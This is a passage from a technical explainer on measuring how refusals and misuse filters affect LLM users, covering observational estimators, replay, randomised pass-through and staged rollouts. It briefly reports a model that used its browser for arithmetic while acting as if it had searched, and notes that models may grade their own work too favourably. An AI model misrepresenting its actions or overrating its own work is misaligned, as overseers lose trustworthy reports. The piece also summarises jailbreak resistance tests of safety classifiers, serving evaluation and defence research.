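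The AUCs show that Kireyev's trees predict well which prompts the models refuse, but accurate prediction doesn't guarantee that they removed the confounding. Embedding matching provides better evidence. It uses no trees, and its estimates differ from those of AIPW by a median of only 1.2 points. The gap is larger for models that matter to some of the headline results, at 13 points for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and 7 for Koala. Kireyev has released the embeddings, labels and code, so other researchers could repeat the analysis with neural networks and linear models.

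### The same users again and again

In the largest dataset, 93% of conversations came from an IP address that appears more than once, so treating conversations as independent makes the results look much more certain than they are. For GPT-3.5, the confidence interval around the estimate of +8.2 points runs from 6.0 to 10.3 if conversations are assumed to be independent. Clustering by address makes the standard error 6.55 times as large, and the interval then includes zero.

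Clustering reduces the number of datasets with a significant drop from nine of 13 to seven, and the number with a significant rise from one to none. The precision test, however, used the unclustered intervals. With the clustered intervals in the table, four datasets would exceed the 12-point limit, including the two with the largest effects.

An IP address doesn't reliably identify one person. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), which also analyses WildChat, removed 3,099 addresses that probably belonged to shared networks, along with their 677,000 conversations. It still advises caution about results for individual users. LMSYS has no user identifiers, so Kireyev clustered those conversations by near-duplicate prompt.

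Scripts may have sent some of the near-duplicates. In *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found groups of prompts built on one template that may have been submitted this way in bulk. A script that sends each prompt only once never follows up, whatever the response, so such conversations would pull the estimated effect towards zero.

Repeat users can also bias the estimate itself, which clustering does not correct. In the three largest WildChat datasets, 77% to 84% of the embedding-matched pairs came from the same address. If someone responds to a refusal by opening a new conversation with the same prompt, the first conversation counts as abandoned even though the user has not left. When Kireyev matched only conversations from different addresses, the effect changed from −11.9 to −27.6 points for GPT-4 Turbo's November 2023 version and from +7.0 to +1.9 points for GPT-3.5.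 The prompts in these pairs were less alike, which may explain part of the change.

### Relabelling the refusals

The grader's labels define the treatment here rather than the outcome. The two graders agreed on 89% of first responses. When Kireyev used WildGuard alone, six of the seven significant drops remained significant, though these intervals don't account for repeat users. The exception was Vicuna-13B, whose estimate shrank from −7.1 to −1.8 points.

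The smaller effects were less stable. The estimate for Llama-13B without safety training went from +0.3 to a significant −2.4 points, so it is weak evidence that refusals don't discourage users in models without safety training. In GPT-4o-mini's general sample, WildGuard classified 82% of the supposed refusals as answers. That model may often have declined partially or politely, in which case the two graders were measuring different treatments.

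Kireyev also calculated how many refusals would have to be mislabelled to reverse each result in the worst case, where none of the mislabelled users continued. Reversing the seven significant drops would take 24% to 51% of all labelled refusals. The real thresholds may be lower. When Kireyev changed labels in two datasets and reran the whole analysis, the sign flipped at 24.5% instead of 28.9% in one and at 17.6% instead of 31.5% in the other. Both figures are well above the shares of refusals on which the graders disagreed, 12.5% and 4.5% respectively.

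### From further messages to misuse

Users who continue after a refusal often haven't accepted it. Kireyev used a language model to classify follow-up messages. Among those that followed a refusal and contained text, 58% repeated or rephrased the refused request, and another 20% escalated with attempts to get around the refusal. After an answer, only 6.5% contained such attempts.

The study's estimates therefore can't be used as estimates of misuse. About 140 of every 1,000 users whom GPT-4 Turbo's November 2023 version refused continued. At the average rates, about 110 of those 140 would have pressed the same request. Assuming the requests were harmful, the refusals would have been followed by 55 harmful outputs if half of these users succeeded and zero if none did. The effect on further messages would be −13.4 points in both cases.

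To study misuse, an analyst would need an outcome such as whether the user received a harmful output in the following week, including in new conversations. WildChat's dates and IP addresses allow a rough version of this measure, but LMSYS has neither. The analyst would also have to count the first response separately, since a refusal is harmless by definition.

Then someone has to grade the responses. Both collections include scores from OpenAI's moderation tool, but these are a poor measure of dangerous help. *WildChat* (2024) reports that 88.5% of the user messages the tool flagged were sexual. For LMSYS, Zheng and colleagues report categories for sexual content, harassment, violence, hate and self-harm, but none for hacking or weapons. They also warn that the tool misses a lot.

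A study of a new policy or filter would also need a different treatment. Random refusals provide information about borderline requests, which is useful to a developer considering a small shift in the refusal boundary. They provide little information about requests that a model always refuses, and none about a filter that always makes the same decision on identical prompts.

Finally, the logs would have to be much larger. In LMSYS, 368 conversations with GPT-4 contained a flagged user message, and 109 contained a flagged response. That is far too few to train outcome models on 1,025 covariates, even before removing flags unrelated to serious misuse.

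## Replay, randomised pass-through and staged rollouts as alternatives

A researcher with a public log can study only the refusals it records, but a developer can also run old prompts through both versions of its system, let a small random sample of blocked requests through, or choose which accounts get a filter first. These designs need fewer assumptions than AIPW on an ordinary log, but they measure different parts of a filter's effect.

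| Design | What it estimates | Main premise, besides a correct grader |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Harm in the first response that the change affects | The test system and prompts match the live ones |
| Randomised pass-through | Effect of a block, including what the user does next, for the kinds of request let through | One user's result doesn't affect another's |
| Rollout in random order | Effect of having the filter, until the last group gets it | Groups don't affect each other |
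| Difference-in-differences | Effect on the groups that got the filter early | Parallel trends |
| AIPW on an ordinary log | Any of these effects, where there is overlap | No missing confounder, and at least one good model |

### Running logged prompts through both systems

In a replay, the developer samples logged prompts and runs them through both the old and the new system. Only a grader sees the responses, and labels them without knowing which system produced each one. Because the developer sees both outcomes for the same prompt, there is no confounding to adjust for, and overlap doesn't matter.

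Replay therefore works in the cases where AIPW fails most badly. In the earlier example of 1,000 nerve-agent requests that a filter always blocked, the estimate from the log was that the blocks had prevented 20 harmful answers, when the true number was 500. A developer could instead send 100 of these requests to the unfiltered model in a sealed test environment. If 50 of the answers were harmful, the estimate would be 500, with a 95% interval from about 400 to 600.

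Replay is also precise, because prompts that both systems handle alike cancel out exactly. The retrained filter in an earlier example blocked 100 harmful answers that the old filter had allowed, and allowed 20 that it had blocked. Only these 120 answers affect the estimate of 80 harmful answers prevented on net, which has a standard error of about √120, or 11.

Replay omits L, the harm avoided or added because users behave differently afterwards. The replay estimate is 80 whether the blocked users rephrase their requests or give up.

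Later messages in a logged conversation cause a related problem, because users wrote them in reply to the old system. A user may have rephrased a request because the old model refused it, and wouldn't have done so if the new model had answered. The comparison is most reliable at the first message that the two systems handle differently.

### How well replay predicts real traffic

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested replay on four GPT-5 releases, using 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations that OpenAI had stripped of account identifiers. They picked random user messages, kept the conversation before each one, and had another model write the next response. A GPT-5 grader then counted how often each of 20 kinds of undesired behaviour occurred per 100,000 responses. After each release, the researchers compared these rates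 with those in real traffic.

Replay was good at predicting which kinds of disallowed content would become more or less common. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, replay got the direction right in 12 (92%), compared with 7 (54%) for a test set of prompts that had caused trouble before. Three of the test set's six misses were ties on extremism, where no model had failed on any of its prompts. Over all 27 cases, including small changes, replay was right in 20 and the test set in 16.

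Two of the categories, help with violent wrongdoing and help with non-violent wrongdoing, are close to this subject's definition of misuse. The next table gives the percentage changes implied by the published rates.

| Kind of help | Change of model | Change in replay | Change in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent | GPT-5 to 5.1 | −45% | −44% |
| Violent | 5.1 to 5.2 | −58% | +26% |
| Violent | 5.2 to 5.4 | −39% | −36% |
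| Non-violent | GPT-5 to 5.1 | −24% | −24% |
| Non-violent | 5.1 to 5.2 | −27% | −44% |
| Non-violent | 5.2 to 5.4 | −39% | −14% |

Three of the six predictions are very close, and one is badly wrong. Some of the error is noise, because at a rate of 20 per 100,000, a sample of 200,000 conversations contains only about 40 cases. The last column also includes the effect of changes in users and their prompts between releases, as well as the effect of the model.

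For GPT-5.4, replay predicted behaviour rates no better overall than assuming they would stay the same as under GPT-5.2, but it was more accurate for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more.

The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do sums while acting as if it had searched for something. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and real traffic had 35.2, about 21 times as many. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on prompts from its own deployment. Any gap between that replay and real traffic comes from the test environment, and any gap between the two replays comes from the prompts. The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect test environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

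The likely cause was software that generated responses differently from the live product, which OpenAI has since fixed. Tool use is harder to replay, because an agent's next step can depend on files and websites that have changed since. In a test on OpenAI's internal coding sessions, another model simulated the tools' outputs. At first, a judge mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time. When the simulator was also given the original session, the code as it was at the time and a database of past outputs, this rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give.

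A filter that only reads text is much easier to replay than a coding agent. Even so, the developer should run both the old and the new system in the test environment, rather than compare a replay of the new system with the old one's log, because errors that affect both runs equally will mostly cancel.

Outside researchers can use public prompts, but the predictions were less accurate with these. The predicted rates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average with prompts from WildChat, compared with 1.75 with recent ChatGPT prompts. A harm that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of a million, so a developer can sample high-risk prompts more heavily and correct for this with weights, as in an audit of grader labels.

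### Why reweighting logged responses fails

Reusing the responses already in the log would take fewer resources. If a new model would have been twice as likely as the old one to write a logged response, that response could count double. This is inverse probability weighting with the whole response as the treatment.

Landesberg and Narayan tried it on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. They used five versions of a chatbot: a Llama model, an exact copy of it, the same model with different instructions, a larger Llama model, and one that was deliberately unhelpful. The outcome was response quality, as scored by GPT-5. The table shows how often each method ranked two versions correctly.

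| Method | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% |
| Weighting logged responses | 38% |
| Weighting, with the weights evened out | 47% |
| Fresh responses from each version | 94.4% |
| Doubly robust, with fresh and logged responses | 94.1% |

The doubly robust estimator also had the fresh responses, so its score means that the weighted log added nothing useful to them.

Weighting failed because a response's probability is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens (words or parts of words). If a new model gives each of 200 tokens a probability 5% higher than the old model did, the response gets a weight of 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. The computed probabilities were also unreliable. The exact copy should have given every response a weight of 1, but its weights varied so much that the effective sample size was only 26% of the actual size.

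For the other versions, the sample was worth less than 1% of its size. Evening out the weights raised this to more than 80%, yet the estimates remained poor, because no weight can supply responses that the old model hardly ever wrote. Landesberg and Narayan prove that the standard error is at least

(σα / √(βn)) × √(1 + χ²).

Here α and β are the shares of the new and old models' responses, respectively, that are typical of the new model, σ is the smallest spread of outcomes among these responses, and χ² measures how differently the two models distribute their probability among them. For the three versions that really differed from the original, α was 0.9 and β was between 0.19 and 0.49, so α/√β was at most about 2. Yet they estimated the total inflation at 24 to 61 times. By this formula, most of it must come from χ², so the two models must have differed in how often they gave each of the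 typical responses.

A filter decision has only two values, so its weight doesn't grow with the length of the text. In the two-type example, no weight exceeds 4. The failure of whole-response weighting is therefore not a reason to avoid AIPW for a filter that covered only some accounts. Landesberg and Narayan also expect weighting to remain usable for short outputs and for choices between tools.

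New safety training, by contrast, can change the wording of every answer. An analyst could reduce each response to "refused" or "answered" and weight by the probability of refusal. But this assumes the old and new models' answers to the same prompt are equally harmful, which is doubtful when the training aimed to make answers safer.

### Letting a random few through

To learn what people do after getting an answer it would normally withhold, the developer has to give that answer to some of them. Payment companies face the same problem and can't use replay at all, because fraud shows up only when the cardholder disputes the charge. Stripe, an online payment processor, tells merchants in its documentation that they have "no way of knowing" which blocked charges would have been fraudulent.

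Stripe estimated how much fraud its filter catches by letting through a random sample of the payments it would otherwise block. Manapat's talk *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models* explains the method with invented numbers. Out of a million payments, 100,000 have a risk score above 50, so the filter would block them. Stripe lets a random 5% of these through, and 4,000 of the 5,000 turn out to be fraudulent. Each payment let through represents 20 that the filter would block, so about 80,000 of the 100,000 are fraudulent. Another 10,000 fraudulent payments score below 50, so the filter would catch about 80,000 out of 90,000, or 89%.

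A later version let through more payments just above the threshold and very few with the highest scores, perhaps one in 1,000 or 10,000. For every payment, Stripe logged its score, its chance of being let through, what the filter would have done and what happened. The propensities are therefore known exactly, and no hidden confounder can affect which payments get through. Manapat compares the fraud this allows to a budget, where the risk team might let the people evaluating the filter incur, say, $10,000 of fraud a month.

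Netflix similarly chooses the pictures that advertise its shows at random for a small share of traffic, and logs the probability of each choice. *Multimedia Asset Personalization via Multimodal Embeddings at Netflix* (Kong, Abbasi and colleagues, 2026) used this traffic to compare three new versions of the system that picks the pictures. The version that combined two changes did best in the weighted estimates, and was also the only one with a significant gain in A/B tests lasting at least four weeks.

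How often to let requests through depends on what the developer already knows. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026) show in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* that choosing uniformly at random whether to let each request through limits the worst-case error when the developer knows neither the outcomes nor which policy it will want to evaluate. A developer that knows more can get better estimates from the same amount of data by using other probabilities.

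For a misuse filter, the AIPW variance formula leads to a simple rule. Let h be the chance that a blocked request would draw a harmful answer, c the damage such an answer would do, and σ the spread of the outcome of interest among similar requests. For a fixed amount of expected damage, the estimate is most precise when the chance of letting a request through is proportional to

σ / √(hc).

If two requests have the same σ, but answering one would do 100 times as much damage, that one should get through a tenth as often. Likewise, a request with a 90% chance of a harmful answer should get through a third as often as one with a 10% chance.

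The developer should randomise each account once and keep that assignment for the whole study. If each blocked message had a separate 2% chance of being let through, someone who tried 50 times would have a 64% chance of getting at least one through, and the experiment would weaken the filter for the most determined users.

### When is it acceptable to answer?

The obvious objection is that the developer would knowingly help some people harm victims who never agreed to take part. Stripe's losses are sums of money it can plan for, whereas an answer about biological weapons could do irreparable damage. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked and passed to a weaker model, because misuse could be catastrophic. Letting through even one in 10,000 of the worst requests would be hard to reconcile with that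 policy.

Random pass-through would also be unnecessary for measuring the first response, because the developer can generate the withheld answer, grade it, and delete it without delivering it. The remaining reason to use it is to learn how users behave afterwards, which is worth much less than preventing a severe harm.

The objection is weaker for mild harms and for requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* explains that the company sets its classifiers to block some requests it knows are likely benign, as a safety margin. Answering a small random sample of these requests would mostly help people with legitimate questions.

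Suppose a filter against abusive messages blocks 20,000 requests a month, each from a different account, and the developer lets a random 2% through. If 30% of those 400 requests get an abusive answer, the study causes 120 abusive messages, but the developer also learns how these users behave afterwards compared with those who stayed blocked. People who want an insult may give up more easily than people who want a weapon, so the developer can't infer much from the result about the most dangerous requests.

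Sometimes an unfiltered group exists without randomisation. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports one such case. Researchers could use these chats to help establish what the model says without the filter, but not to estimate how much misuse the filter prevents among the public, because contractors write to the model for different reasons than attackers do.

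### What developers have measured on live traffic

Published tests of filters on real traffic mostly measure how often the filter triggers. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which block help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, are the best-documented case. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reports that running the first version on 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Anthropic describes the increase as statistically insignificant in its summary. The headline result, a fall in successful jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, came from automated tests rather than live traffic.

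The next version ran in shadow on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month and flagged 0.05% of queries. In a side-by-side comparison by Cunningham and colleagues, the older system refused 0.073% of production traffic, which makes the drop about a third. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the result too generously as an 87% drop in refusals of harmless queries. That figure uses the 0.38% from the small sample as its baseline, and the 0.05% covers all flagged queries, including any harmful ones.

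Cunningham and colleagues tested the filter by having volunteers try to break it. About 198,000 attempts produced one serious vulnerability. This is good evidence that the filter is hard to defeat, but the volunteers and their questions don't represent ordinary misuse.

The same month of shadow traffic could have provided an estimate of harm prevented. Because a shadow filter takes no action, the log contains the answers it would have blocked. It would flag about 500 of every million queries. If a grader found that 300 of those answers were harmful, the filter would prevent 300 harmful answers per million queries beyond those that existing safeguards stop, assuming users didn't change their behaviour in response.

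A newer Anthropic method has the model assess each conversation for misuse right after it responds. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that on Fable 5 the method flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags, with a false-positive rate of 1%. This measures agreement between two detectors. A developer that used such assessments to grade a replay should check them against human labels, since a model may rate its own work too highly, as Landesberg and Narayan found when GPT-4o-mini graded its own code.

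### Randomising the order of a rollout

Developers roll out many filters to accounts or countries in stages anyway. If the developer randomises the order, the groups still waiting serve as a control group, and the developer knows the propensities. This is easier to defend than permanently leaving a random group without the filter, especially when the developer couldn't switch everyone over at once.

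The number of groups matters more than the number of conversations. With six countries, three of them early, there are only 20 ways to choose the early ones. Even the strongest possible result, in which the three early countries have the three largest falls in misuse, would happen by luck one time in 20. With 20 countries, ten of them early, there are 184,756 ways to choose.

Comparing each country only with its own past would be much less reliable. The rate of the typical behaviour that Williams and colleagues tracked varied more within a deployment than between deployments, although the largest differences were between deployments. Updates to the models' hidden instructions may explain part of the variation. A fall in misuse after a filter launch could easily be the same size as these ordinary swings.

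The experiment ends when the last group gets the filter, so it captures only a few weeks of adaptation. Jailbreaks also spread between countries, so users in countries that get the filter later may know a way around it before they get it.

### When the order was not random

If staff chose the order, difference-in-differences can still remove any fixed difference between the early and late groups. But it assumes parallel trends, and *Doubly Robust Semiparametric Difference-in-Differences Estimators with High-Dimensional Data* (2020) points out that this assumption easily fails when the groups differ in characteristics that affect how the outcome changes.

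Suppose consumers hold 80% of accounts in the early countries and 40% in the late ones, and businesses hold the rest. A jailbreak is fading among consumers, so their misuse would fall from 100 to 60 per 10,000 accounts even without the filter, while misuse by businesses would stay at 10. The filter halves the remaining misuse.

| Misuse per 10,000 accounts | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
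| Early countries, with the filter | 82 | 25 | −57 |
| Late countries, without it | 46 | 30 | −16 |

Plain difference-in-differences gives −57 + 16 = −41, but the true effect in the early countries is −25, because misuse there would have fallen to 50 anyway. Comparing early and late countries separately for consumers and businesses corrects the error. The difference is −30 for consumers and −5 for businesses, and the weighted average is 0.8 × (−30) + 0.2 × (−5) = −25.

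With many covariates, this calls for learned models again. Sant'Anna and Zhao (2020), in *Doubly Robust Difference-in-Differences Estimators*, need parallel trends only among units with the same covariates. Let ΔYi be the change in account i's misuse, and let m̂Δ(Xi) be the change predicted from accounts without the filter. Apart from a rescaling of the control weights, the score is

φi = [Ti − (1 − Ti) ê(Xi) / (1 − ê(Xi))] × (ΔYi − m̂Δ(Xi)) / p.

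This is the earlier ATT score with the change in misuse in place of its level. It gives the right answer in large samples if either ê or m̂Δ is correct. It relaxes unconfoundedness by allowing early accounts to be more malicious in ways the log doesn't record, as long as this doesn't make their misuse change differently over time.

Whether that condition holds depends on the scale. Suppose interest in a jailbreak falls by 40% everywhere, which takes misuse from 100 to 60 in the early group and from 50 to 30 in the late group. Misuse falls by 20 more cases in the early group, so a filter that did nothing would seem to prevent 20 cases. In percentages, the trends are parallel and the apparent effect is zero. The analyst has to decide which scale makes sense, and can check how close to parallel the trends were on each scale in the months before the rollout.

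Sant'Anna and Zhao also cover data in which each period has different units, so a developer could use the method on a log without account identifiers. The developer would have to assume that the mix of users in each group stays the same, which fails if blocked users abandon their accounts and open new ones in countries without the filter.

### What AIPW still adds

AIPW is still useful when the filter is randomised. If a developer randomly applies a filter to half of its new accounts and a tenth of its old ones, the filtered and unfiltered accounts will differ in age, and AIPW corrects for this using the known propensities. Good outcome models also make the estimate more precise, though not by much when misuse is rare. A model that explains 10% of the variation in the outcome shortens the confidence interval by only about 5%.

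Using what the developer knows about the two policies can help more. Jeunen (2026), in *Accelerating A/B-Tests with Counterfactual Estimation*, observes that cases which both policies treat alike add noise to an A/B test but no information about the difference between them. The remedy is to give each case the weight

[P_new(a | x) − P_old(a | x)] / P_test(a | x),

where the terms are the probabilities of the action a under the new policy, the old policy and the test as a whole. The weight is zero wherever the policies agree. Jeunen proves that this estimator, with a suitable baseline subtracted from the outcome, never has a higher variance than the usual difference in means, but has tested it only in simulations.

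In the earlier threshold example, lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.6 prevents 150 harmful answers per 100,000 messages. An A/B test with 100,000 messages on each side would produce, on average, 245 harmful answers with the old threshold and 95 with the new one. The standard error of the difference is √(245 + 95), or about 18. Counting only messages that score between 0.6 and 0.8, which the two thresholds treat differently, reduces the standard error to √150, or about 12. Comparing all messages would need 2.3 times as much traffic to be as precise.

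AIPW is most useful for later behaviour, which a grader can't judge from a replay. Advertisers have the same problem because they can't observe clicks on an ad they never showed. Meta's advertising system doesn't log propensities, so Malmir, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond IPS*, replayed past requests through several new ranking models and used an outcome model to predict the clicks. On production traffic, they identified the best ranking model most often when they added a doubly robust correction. They also derived a rule for when to run an A/B test instead, based on how many of a new model's ads are unlike anything in the log.

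A developer can split the estimate in a similar way, using replay to measure the harm in the first response that the filter changes and AIPW to estimate only the harm in what users do afterwards. In the example of the retrained filter, replay would give a figure of 80 harmful answers prevented. If the AIPW estimate were that blocked users went on to obtain 50 harmful answers they wouldn't otherwise have sought, the net effect would be 30 prevented. A missing confounder could distort only the AIPW estimate of 50.
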